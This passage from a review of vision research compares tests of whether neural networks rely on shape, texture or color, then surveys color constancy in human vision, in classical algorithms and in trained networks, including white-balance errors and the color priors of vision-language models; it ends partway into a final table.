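Everyday photographs may favor local shape because the objects in them have distinctive parts. Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. To account for differences in difficulty between collections, they rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

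Networks for everyday photographs again lost the most performance from shuffling and little from the texture filter or grayscale. On the medical images, removing color usually caused a large loss, except on chest X-rays, which have no color to remove. Pathologists stain tissue to make its structures visible, and dermatologists look at the color of a lesion, so color carries diagnostic information in those images. The loss from weakening texture ranged from moderate on tissue slides and blood cells to small on retinas and skin lesions.

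Weakening texture hurt performance on all five aerial image datasets, and more than it did in either of the other domains. Many of the aerial categories, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns seen from above and have no distinct outline. Removing color also hurt performance, probably because color is correlated with land cover.

Since the architecture was the same throughout, these differences must come from the images and the training. Pretraining accounts for some of them, because in the main comparison most of the networks for everyday images were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the aerial networks on ImageNet too, their losses from weakened texture or color shrank by up to 20%, but the overall pattern held. The medical results are the least secure. The network for retinal images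 averaged only 44% accuracy across its categories on unaltered images, so results expressed as a share of that baseline are weak evidence of what a good retinal classifier would use.

### Residue, artifacts and unequal damage

No filter removes exactly one cue. In a check on 800 photographs, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, by two standard measures, so a network could still have used the remaining texture. The filter also weakened edges somewhat. Shuffling also leaves some shape, since a small ear can remain whole inside a square.

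Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges where unrelated squares meet. To measure how much harm these edges do, Burgert and colleagues copied them from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones.

| Retained accuracy | Seams only, 4 by 4 | Shuffled, 4 by 4 | Seams only, 8 by 8 | Shuffled, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
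| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more harm than the seams alone, so the seams explain only part of the effect, but that part can be large. On the 8 by 8 grid, drawing lines over an intact photograph reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half. On the 4 by 4 grid, the lines accounted for most of the retrained ResNet-50's loss in accuracy. The lines also interrupt real contours a little, so this control slightly overstates the harm from artifacts.

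A deeper problem is that the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert's measures, the texture filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Networks may have lost more from shuffling simply because it was harsher. Such measures also don't show how much an alteration harms recognition. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Ning Jiang, Tianyi Luo and colleagues move a photograph five pixels to the side. The shape measures drop sharply, although the picture is just as easy to recognize.

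Their remedy is to compare treatments that do equal damage to the differences between categories. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, and find the combinations of these that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. Separability is then

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the category averages lie and $S_W$ how widely images scatter around the average of their own category. The damage done by a treatment is the share of separability that it removes:

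$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means that the categories are as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture. They varied the strength of both and compared results at similar SDI. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. This suggests that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert's group concluded.

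Matching the damage is the right principle, but it may not have caused the reversal. At a single unmatched setting, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Much of the reversal could therefore come from the choice of treatments. Bending an ear leaves it connected and recognizable, so distortion may spare the local shape that shuffling destroys. Gaussian blur damages contours more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang's group attributes to texture may be loss of local shape. The index also depends on the measurements behind it, and networks may use quite different ones to separate the categories.

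Whether a standard CNN relies more on texture or on local shape thus remains unsettled, and the answer may depend on how the two are distinguished. The studies agree on color. Converting images to grayscale did the least damage to all ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested, five CNNs and five transformers, and to most of the models in Burgert's everyday-photograph test. Both groups also found that transformers generally held up better than older CNNs.

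### Each cue on its own

Removal tests can't show whether a network can recognize an object from a cue it seldom needs. Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS to measure sensitivity to each cue directly. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, including the outline and the distinctive parts. For example, an iPod and a comic book have nearly the same rectangular outline but different parts inside it.

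The test has 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. For each category the researchers collected 300 photographs and used a segmentation program to separate the object from the background. To make a shape image, they blurred the inside of the object to suppress its texture, then traced the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranged them into a continuous surface. They discarded failures by hand, although a version without this step led to the same conclusions.

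They also changed the scoring. The original test maps a network's answers to 16 categories, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a network's top guesses for a cat-shaped image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If "rabbit" is not among the allowed answers, "cat" moves up to first place and the test counts a shape answer. Kim's group ranks the correct category among all the labels the network knows and averages the reciprocal of that rank:

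$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct category for image $i$. First place earns 1, second place earns 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure.

With all labels allowed, CNNs trained on ImageNet identified the shape in 4% of the old conflict images and the texture in 21%. Three quarters of their predictions matched neither cue. On the new images, they identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Some improvement was inevitable because each new image contains only one cue and comes from a category chosen for that cue. Still, the figures for the old images are low enough to suggest that networks do not clearly recognize any category in many of them.

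People also found the new images clearer. Of the 88 raters, 66 classified the new images and 22 the old ones. The researchers measured agreement among raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture | Correct on shape | Correct on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 | 78% | 42% |
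| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |

Raters of the old images had a harder task, because they had to name two categories in one picture while raters of the new images named only one. The low agreement on texture therefore reflects interference from the shape as well as poor textures. It is still worrying for a test of preference, since a choice between two cues means little if people can't identify one of them.

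The new scores make the weakness of the ratio visible in real networks. Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Four of them show the range:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias, old images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern, with mixed and altered images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Stylized and ordinary images together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
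| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias of the four, but it is the worst at recognizing objects from their contours. Its ability to use texture also declined, so its high shape bias must come from how it handles the conflict images. The network with modern training has the lowest shape bias in the table and the highest shape sensitivity. It got better at using both cues, but shape bias is a ratio and doesn't measure that joint improvement.

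Across the 32 networks, higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs went with higher sensitivity to both shape and texture. In the old test, the more accurate networks preferred texture when researchers varied only the training of a ResNet-50, but preferred shape when they varied the architecture. With the new images, a relative preference for shape went with accuracy in both comparisons. These correlations don't show that shape sensitivity causes accuracy, because a network that is better at recognition in general will probably do better on both contours and surfaces.

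In CNNs, architecture seems to impose a trade-off between shape and texture sensitivity, unlike training. CNNs with a larger receptive field (the region of the image that can affect a single unit) were more sensitive to shape, with a correlation of 0.94, and those with a smaller one were more sensitive to texture, with a correlation of 0.91. The extreme case is BagNet-9, whose units each receive information from a region only nine pixels wide. It scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, yet still classified 46% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

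REFINED-BIAS also combines the two sensitivities into a ratio that Kim and colleagues call preference, but no image in the test sets one cue against the other, so the ratio can't show which cue a network would follow if the two conflicted. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so equal scores on clocks and strawberries don't mean that a network uses shape and texture equally when it recognizes a cat.

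The evidence that the test works is also somewhat circular. The researchers reasoned that certain kinds of training should increase the use of shape, and treated the rise in the test's scores after such training as evidence that it works. They judged that Burgert's removal method failed by the same standard. But if stylized training, for example, increases the use of shape less than its inventors hoped, a test that showed no increase would be right. The expected increases also disappeared when Kim's group tried categories without a distinctive shape or texture, so the results may not extend far beyond the 20 categories they chose.

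### The same pieces in two arrangements

The contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS contain both global and local shape, so a network could recognize a clock from its hands alone. Doshi and colleagues isolate the effect of arrangement with visual anagrams, in which the same 16 pieces form two different animals.

A diffusion model produced the pairs. At each step of removing noise, the researchers had it estimate the noise twice. One estimate, $\epsilon^{(1)}$, was for turning the picture into, say, a wolf. They then rearranged the pieces and obtained an estimate $\epsilon^{(2)}$ for turning the rearranged picture into an elephant. Moving the second estimate back into the original order, written $\Pi^{-1}$, let them add the two:

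$$\epsilon = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}(\epsilon^{(2)})$$

Removing this combined noise pushes every piece toward something that can be part of both a wolf and an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both animals. A network that identified the pieces and ignored their order would give the same answer twice and score zero. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing gets both right about 1.2% of the time.

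Scores ranged from near chance to near the human level. A ResNet-50 got 17% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, got 78%. These two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network is sensitive to how parts fit together. The medium-sized version of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, got 61%.

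Training on stylized images, adversarial training and keeping most units in a layer inactive are the three usual ways of raising shape bias. All three raised it substantially but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all. The result for adversarial training fits the low shape sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measured in adversarially trained models on entirely different images.

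A network might solve an anagram from the seams, where different pieces meet in the two versions. BagNets are well suited to this because they detect small local patterns, and they can't relate distant parts of an image. The three that Doshi and colleagues tested got between 1% and 6% of the pairs right, so the seams contain very little useful information.

Further experiments show where the successful networks combine the pieces. In DINOv2, the score fell steeply when the researchers restricted self-attention in the middle layers so that each patch could draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but it barely changed when they allowed only more distant patches. The ordinary transformer depended much less on distant patches. In a large caption-trained model, two images made of the same pieces started out with similar internal representations, but by the last layers similarity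 depended only on the animal. In the ResNet-50, images with the same pieces stayed the most similar through every layer.

The anagrams are paintings in black on a gray background, which may put some networks at a disadvantage. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while the web images behind SigLIP probably include many drawings and paintings. Part of the gap between 24% and 78% could therefore come from familiarity with the style. Familiarity would not explain the DINOv2 results, where the score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the reach of attention.

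### What each measure captures

The measures can agree when one cue dominates training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over small photographs and made it match the label more and more often in training. Accuracy then fell both when the texture was misleading and when it was absent. The measures agree less for networks trained on ordinary photographs.

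| Measure | What it captures | Where it agrees with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on conflict images | Which cue decides the answer when shape and texture disagree | With Jiang and colleagues' matched removal: standard CNNs favor texture |
| Retained accuracy (Burgert and colleagues) | How much recognition suffers when a cue is weakened | With anagrams: a standard ResNet-50 makes little use of overall arrangement |
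| Retained accuracy at matched damage (Jiang and colleagues) | The same, adjusted for how much category information each treatment destroys | With Burgert and colleagues: CNNs trained on everyday photographs depend little on color |
| Sensitivity (REFINED-BIAS) | How well a network recognizes objects from contours or surface alone | With anagrams: strong adversarial training does not improve the use of shape |
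| Anagram score (Doshi and colleagues) | Whether a network can use the arrangement of parts when the parts give no answer | With REFINED-BIAS: BagNets can barely use shape |

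## Color constancy and what networks do when the light changes

Most networks lose little accuracy when color is removed from everyday photographs. In use, though, color changes far more often than it disappears. A banana reflects a different mixture of light to the camera at noon, at dusk and under a kitchen lamp, and a network that associates only the noon mixture with bananas may not recognize the fruit in the other two lights. People usually see much the same yellow in all three. Seeing a surface as the same color when the light falling on it has changed is called color constancy.

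### One reading, many surfaces

No camera or eye measures the color of a surface directly. What reaches the sensor is the light that falls on the surface, multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. Foster (2011), in *Color Constancy*, a review of research on human vision, writes this as

$$c(\lambda) = r(\lambda)\,e(\lambda)$$

where $e(\lambda)$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $r(\lambda)$ is the reflectance of the surface and $c(\lambda)$ is the light that arrives at the sensor. A camera reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and multiplying these channel by channel is a fair approximation.

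| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| White light | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading from A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Surface B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| Yellowish light | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reading from B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Surface A is a strong orange-brown that reflects six times as much red as blue. Surface B is duller and reflects only three times as much. Under different lights, the two surfaces give the same three numbers, so the reading alone can't distinguish them. Many other surfaces are also possible, because dividing the reading by almost any light gives a surface that would have produced it under that light.

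Brainard (2002), in *Color Constancy*, points out that the equation assumes even lighting and flat, matte surfaces, and that these assumptions never hold outside the laboratory. One side of a cube may face a yellowish lamp and another a bluish window, and a red wall reflects reddish light onto nearby objects. The same paint can therefore appear as several colors in one photograph.

Reducing the spectrum to three numbers adds another ambiguity, because two surfaces can match under one light and differ under another. Such pairs, called metamers, seem to matter less in practice. In *Color constancy in real-world settings*, Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) compared the colors of 17 everyday objects with 11,302 measured reflectances under five lights. They found an average of about six metamers per object, and none for eight of the objects.

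The main difficulty is therefore that the light is unknown. Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell pointed out in 1986 that color constancy is impossible without some restriction on which lights and surfaces can occur. Every theory of constancy assumes such a restriction and fails in scenes that violate it.

### Scaling each channel

The oldest theory still in use comes from Johannes von Kries, who proposed at the start of the twentieth century that the eye adjusts the sensitivity of each of its three types of cone separately. In modern notation, the adjusted signal in channel $k$ is

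$$a_k = g_k\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the reading and $g_k$ is the gain for that channel. If the gains are one divided by the light, the correction works perfectly in the example above. Dividing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by (1.2, 1, 0.6) gives back surface B.

Brainard separates two claims in this theory. The first is that three separate gains describe all of adaptation. Careful laboratory tests refute this, because some adjustment happens after the signals from different cones have combined, and some adjustment subtracts from the signals instead of multiplying them. Still, the three gains describe people's color matches quite well under ordinary lights and surfaces. The second claim, that each gain depends only on the average response of the same type of cone to the surrounding scene, fails even in fairly natural scenes.

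Engineers adopted the scaling early in computer vision. According to *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors*, they computed the gains from the scene by assuming either that its average color is gray or that it contains a white patch.

### Guessing the light from the scene

The gray-world rule assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to gray, so any tint in the average must come from the light. To remove the tint, a program scales the channels until their averages are equal:

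$$c'_k = c_k\,\frac{m}{m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the average reading in channel $k$ and $m$ is the mean of the three averages.

Suppose a photograph taken in white light shows a lawn with a reflectance of (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and a small gray ball with a reflectance of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The lawn fills almost the whole frame, so the average reading is also about (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). Under the gray-world rule, the green in that average is assumed to come from the light, and each channel is scaled to average about 0.233. This correction turns the lawn gray and the ball violet, at about (0.35, 0.175, 0.70).

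As Foster explains, the rule works if the surfaces in view are a fair sample of surfaces in general. The average doesn't have to be gray, as long as it is known. A program built for a green average would work on the lawn but fail at the beach.

Another rule treats the brightest thing in the scene as white. The brightest blade of grass is still green, so this rule fails on the lawn too. It does better when the brightest spot is a highlight on a wet or glossy surface, which acts as a small mirror for the light, although even highlights sometimes have a tint of their own. Foster notes that the two rules are the ends of a continuum, which one can write as

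$$\hat{e}_k = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} c_k(x)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $\hat{e}_k$ is the estimated light in channel $k$ and the sum covers all $N$ pixels. With $p=1$ this is the plain average of the gray-world rule. As $p$ increases, bright pixels count for more, until only the brightest reading in each channel matters. When experimenters set the two rules against each other in patterns of colored patches, people's estimates of the light mostly followed the average.

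A cue to the color of the light may work in only one kind of scene, like the shortcuts that networks learn. In 2002, Jürgen Golz and Donald MacLeod proposed that the correlation between redness and brightness could distinguish a reddish scene in neutral light from a neutral scene in reddish light. According to Foster, the correlation may hold mainly in scenes with a lot of foliage, and it failed completely in a very large collection of digital photographs.

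### Retinex and the ratios between surfaces

Edwin Land and John McCann took another route in their Retinex models, which date from 1971. These compare the light from one area with the light from other areas along paths through the picture, separately in each channel. If the same light falls on two neighboring surfaces, it cancels out:

$$\frac{r_1 e}{r_2 e} = \frac{r_1}{r_2}$$

A white card with a reflectance of 0.8 in every channel, placed beside the ambiguous surface from the table, gives a reading of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) in white light and (0.96, 0.8, 0.48) in the yellowish light. A viewer who knows that the card is white can therefore tell whether the surface is A or B. Without that knowledge the viewer can't tell, because a cream card with a reflectance of (0.96, 0.8, 0.48) would give the second reading in white light. Ratios only relate surfaces to one another, so Retinex still needs an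 anchor, which in Foster's analysis amounts to an estimate of the light.

Foster also finds Retinex difficult to reconcile with how people perform, though its algorithms became popular in color-management software. Brainard adds that when only the light changes and the surfaces stay the same, Retinex's elaborate calculation comes very close to plain von Kries scaling.

People seem to use the ratios between cone responses to neighboring surfaces, which hardly change when the light does. They can tell a change of light from a change of material in images shown for less than a fifth of a second. In one experiment that Foster reviews, participants described a change of light as a colored wash over the whole display, while a change of material looked uneven.

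### Linear models and Bayesian estimates

Maloney and Wandell asked what would make exact recovery possible. Natural reflectances are smooth curves, so one can describe each surface approximately as a weighted sum of $n$ fixed curves, and each light as a weighted sum of $m$ others. A surface is then just $n$ numbers. Maloney and Wandell proved that with $k$ types of sensor and $s$ surfaces under one light, an observer who knows the fixed curves can recover everything exactly if

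$$k > n \quad \text{and} \quad s > m$$

The number of sensors matters because each surface contributes $k$ readings, one per sensor, and $n$ unknowns. If $k$ equals $n$, solving for the surface's unknowns takes all of its readings, and none remain for working out the light. If there are $n + 1$ sensors, each surface leaves one spare reading, and enough surfaces together determine the light.

A visual system that meets the condition doesn't need gray-world guesses, but people rarely meet it. They have three types of cone, so two curves would have to be enough to describe the surfaces they see, and real surfaces need at least three. Michael D'Zmura and Geoffrey Iverson showed that seeing the same scene under several lights supplies the missing information. Brian Funt, Mark Drew and Jian Ho found that light bouncing between surfaces also helps. It relaxes the condition to $k \ge (2n+m)/3$, which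 three cones satisfy when surfaces and lights need three curves each.

A Bayesian estimate drops the demand for exact recovery and looks for the most probable explanation:

$$p(r, e \mid c) \propto p(c \mid r, e)\,p(r, e)$$

The last factor, the prior, is the probability of meeting a particular surface under a particular light. Suppose surfaces A and B are equally common, and three lights in four are white while the rest are yellowish. The reading (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then favors A by three to one. In the evening, nine lights in ten might be yellowish, and the odds would then be nine to one for B. A program that keeps its daytime prior will still output A and will usually be wrong.

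David Brainard and William Freeman built a Bayesian model of color constancy in 1997. They based its prior for surfaces on the Munsell collection, a standard set of painted color chips, and its prior for lights on measurements of daylight. Foster judged that the average of the prior was critical, though its exact shape was not, and that the model can fail drastically when the surfaces in a scene differ on average from the Munsell chips. The gray-world rule has the same weakness, so a change in which surfaces are common is a distribution shift for both.

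### How constant people are

The results of color constancy experiments depend heavily on what experimenters change along with the light. Brainard describes an experiment from 1999 in which people looked into a chamber lit by theater lamps and adjusted a patch on the far wall until it appeared gray. A hidden projector tinted the patch without affecting the rest of the scene. The constancy index is 1, meaning perfect constancy, if the patch that looks gray reflects the same fraction of the light in each channel under both lamps. It is 0 if people choose the same physical light both times, because they have then made no allowance for the lamps.

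| What changed between the two scenes | Constancy index |
|---|---|
| Only the light | 0.83 |
| The light, and the surfaces so as to cancel its effect on the image | 0.11 |
| The light, and the surfaces so as to keep the average color the same | 0.39 |

The index of 0.11 is unsurprising because the two images were nearly identical, so nobody could have told the lights apart. The index of 0.39 counts against the gray-world rule as an account of human vision. The rule predicts an index of 0 when the averages are equal, so people must also use other evidence about the light.

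Measured color constancy also depends on the instructions. In 1986, Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves asked people to match patches in two patterns under different simulated lights. The constancy index was roughly twice as high when people were told to make the patches look cut from the same piece of paper as when they were told to match hue and saturation. People can evidently judge both the color of the light reaching them and the color of the surface, and a question about "the color" might mean either.

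Gegenfurtner and colleagues reported that earlier estimates of human color constancy ranged from 15% to 80%, and thought the low ones were due to unnatural tasks. They asked 16 people to each hand over a familiar object, such as a green scarf or a red book. Over the following weeks, each person sat in an office with colored filters over the window and picked the best match for the absent object from 1,600 Munsell chips. Constancy averaged 93.9%. In nine cases out of ten, people chose the same chip as in ordinary daylight or a chip next to it.

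The figure depends partly on the formula. Let $a$ be the distance in color space between the match that shows no constancy and the perfect match, $b$ the distance from the person's match to the perfect one, and $c$ the distance from the no-constancy match to the person's match. Two common indices are

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{b}{a} \qquad \text{BR} = \frac{c\cos\varphi}{a}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the shift the person made and the ideal shift. BR, the Brunswick ratio, counts only movement in the right direction. If $a$ is 10 and someone's match lies 3 units to the side of the perfect one, BR is 1 and CI is 0.7.

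Reeves, in *The rosy-fingered dawn*, objects that BR exaggerates constancy, citing an observer who scored 95% by BR and 78% by CI. Gegenfurtner's group used BR because random errors bias CI downward but not BR. Their result doesn't rest on the index alone, since the average error was about the distance between neighboring chips, and people remember the color of a familiar object roughly that accurately. Reeves is surely right, though, that constancy is incomplete in ordinary experience, because the world does look pink at dawn.

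### What memory color adds

Memory color is the color people remember a familiar object having, such as yellow for a banana. It could in principle serve as the reference point that Retinex lacks. If a banana looks greenish, an observer could attribute the green to the light and correct the rest of the scene accordingly. The physiologist Ewald Hering suggested something similar more than a century ago.

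*Chromatic adaptation from achromatic stimuli with implied color* concludes from earlier studies that familiar objects have at most a small effect on color constancy. Relying on them heavily would cause mistakes. Someone who assumed that every banana is yellow would see an unripe banana as a ripe one lit by green light, and so could not use color to judge ripeness.

### Two separate faults

A classifier can make color-related mistakes because it relies on color when it should use shape, or because it fails to correct color for the light. Suppose three models sort the bananas and plums from earlier.

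| Model | Yellow banana in blue light | Yellow plum in white light |
|---|---|---|
| Uses shape only | Correct | Correct |
| Uses color and corrects for the light | Correct | Wrong |
| Uses color without correcting | Unreliable | Wrong |

Better color constancy would help the last model with the banana, but not with the plum, which really is yellow. A model that performs well under every change of light may have excellent constancy or may ignore color. To tell which, a tester has to recolor the object alone as well as the whole scene.

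Reliance on color can cause errors even when the light does not change. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed four open vision-language models pictures of short sentences that mixed positive and negative words, and asked whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Coloring some of the words changed the answers. On a scale from −1 to +1, Qwen2-VL-7B's average rating rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue and fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red. The ratings of two LLaVA models changed by at most 0.06. These are the largest shifts among 36 color schemes, so typical ones are smaller. White-balance correction would not prevent them, because the model registers the colors correctly but treats them as part of the sentence's meaning.

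### White-balance errors

Digital cameras attempt color constancy through white balance, which estimates the color of the light and scales the color channels to compensate. When the estimate is wrong, the whole photograph comes out too blue or too orange. People tend to delete such pictures, so collections gathered from the web contain few of them, and networks trained on those collections have few examples from which to learn to handle color casts.

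Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how white-balance errors affect networks. They needed wrongly balanced versions of ImageNet photographs, but scaling the color channels couldn't produce them because cameras make further adjustments after white balancing. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and versions of each rendered at five white-balance settings in two photographic styles. For each pair of correct and wrong versions, they computed a 3 by 9 matrix that maps the correct colors to the wrong ones. Its inputs are the three color channels and products of them, such as red times green. Given a new photograph, their program finds the photographs in this set with the most similar colors, blends their matrices and applies the result.

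The test set contained ten versions of nearly every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, 491,010 images in all. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each of six classifiers that had never trained on such images.

| Classifier | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19 | 10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.9 |

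The losses are very similar, although the networks differ greatly in depth and accuracy. A strong color cast probably causes a larger loss than these averages, since one of the five settings is usually close to the correct one. But changing the photographic style alters more than the apparent light, which may account for part of the loss. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene lost only 2 to 3 points.

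A color cast lowers accuracy only if a network both uses color and fails to correct for the cast, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. All six classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures are no guide to how a current model would do.

Afifi and Brown tried correcting the test images, correcting both training and test images, and adding simulated errors to the training images. They report notable improvements on two collections of small photographs and on the scene-labeling task. Unlike their simulated errors, ordinary color augmentation shifts the colors of training images at random and can produce purple grass or green skin.

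More recently, *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) compared strategies for improving models that infer a scene's lighting from a photograph. Correcting white balance only at test time worked best and required no retraining, while augmenting the training images made the color errors worse. This result may not carry over to object recognition, because losing some sensitivity to color harms a model that has to output a color but not necessarily a classifier.

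### Networks that learn constancy

Networks trained under varied lighting can learn color constancy without having it programmed in. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) rendered images of an object floating in a simple room. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and the color of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, and a small CNN had to identify the chip. Shape was useless for this task, so the network had to use color, and any failure under new light was a failure to correct for that light.

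Ten copies of the network trained on images lit by 279 different natural lights, and another ten trained on images all lit by the same standard daylight. Both groups did well under the lighting they trained on. The fixed-light networks reached 86% on new images, and the varied-light networks reached 76% on the harder task of handling many lights.

Flachot and colleagues then tested both groups under four unfamiliar lights (yellow, blue, red and green). For the median color, the varied-light networks named the right chip 80% of the time, compared with 0% for the fixed-light networks. Most of the fixed-light networks' errors were larger than they would have been if the networks had only mistaken the tint of the light for the color of the object. Training under a single light does not reward constancy, and testing under that same light did not reveal the problem.

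To find out how the varied-light networks achieved color constancy, the researchers altered the room, which had six colored patches on its back wall. They also ran the classical methods on the unaltered images.

| Condition or method | Median constancy index |
|---|---|
| Network, normal room | 1.00 |
| Network, patches removed | 0.62 |
| Network, background lit by a different light | Below 0 |
| Gray-world estimate with von Kries scaling | 0.48 |
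| True light with von Kries scaling | 0.65 |

The network beat von Kries scaling even when the scaling used the true light. It had probably learned to allow for light reflected from the walls and for the object's position in the room, which a single set of gains can't do. This advantage may not extend far beyond that room. When the light on the background didn't match the light on the object, performance fell sharply, and the error grew with the mismatch (correlation 0.59). The two had always matched in training, so the network had learned to use the background as evidence about the light on the object.

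Copies of the same network used different evidence, although they differed only by chance events in training. Covering the red patch lowered one copy's accuracy by 22% and another's by 2.3%. Constancy was better under yellow light (mean index 0.96) than under red light (0.82). Natural light varies mainly between yellow and blue, so the training set contained more lights like the yellow one. Gegenfurtner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their office study, where people's matches agreed better when the change in light resembled a change in daylight.

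Flachot's networks needed the correct chip for every training image, and children get no such labels. Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, tested whether seeing an object while the light changes could be enough. They rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, with up to eight colored spotlights switching at random from one frame to the next, and collected 1,000 frames of each cube. A small CNN learned to give successive frames similar internal representations by minimizing

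$$\mathcal{L}(z_i, z_j) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ represent two successive frames, the sum runs over the other frames in the batch, $\cos$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator pulls the two frames together. The denominator pushes other frames away, so the network can't satisfy the objective by representing everything identically.

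Ernst and colleagues then froze the network and trained a linear classifier to identify the cube from its representation. This classifier did significantly better than the same classifier trained on raw pixels, and better than a network of the same design trained with labels. It also did better than a network trained on randomly shifted colors instead of changing lights. Information about the spotlights decreased from layer to layer, but a classifier could still recover their colors from the last layer with more than 50% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

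All the cubes had the same shape, so hue was the only lasting property the network could use to match two frames. If the objects had been a banana and a plum, the network could have matched frames by shape and might have learned to ignore color. Its recognition would then have been stable under changing light, but it would not have learned color constancy.

*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) tests whether a trained network uses the same evidence as people by giving both the same task. Twenty people in virtual reality memorized a gray lizard in neutral light, then had to find it among five lizards under colored light. The five ranged from one with the original's reflectance to one that sent the same light to the eye as the original had in neutral light. The network estimated each lizard's reflectance from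 the same scenes.

People and the network both did well when the scene was intact. Both did worse when the researchers removed the evidence from the surface just around the lizard, or changed the objects so that the scene's average color no longer changed with the light. The network had trained on the unaltered versions of these two scenes, which makes its high baseline less impressive. The similar declines are more informative because it had not trained on the altered versions.

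The published version of the study adds a warning about judging a method by its score. The gray-world rule did surprisingly well outdoors under some lights, even after the researchers manipulated the average color, because grass and trees shifted the average toward green, which happened to cancel part of the rule's error.

### Vision-language models and the color they expect

A question about an object's color can have three different answers, and most tests distinguish only two of them. For example, when a banana painted white is under blue light, its pixels are blue, its surface is white, and the usual color of a banana is yellow. A model that answers "blue" has not corrected for the light, one that answers "white" has, and one that answers "yellow" has relied on the usual color of bananas.

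Models sometimes name plain colors differently from people, even when neither light nor expectation is involved. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on single-colored squares. The models agreed with human names for 83% to 100% of 111 typical colors, such as a strong red. On a full set of 330 colors, they agreed with two computational models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time.

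*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. The pictures had no unusual lighting, so pixel and surface color agreed. When asked what color the object in the picture was, each model answered correctly at least 86% of the time. The models had more trouble when asked what color such an object usually is.

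| Model | Usual color, ordinary picture | Usual color, recolored picture |
|---|---|---|
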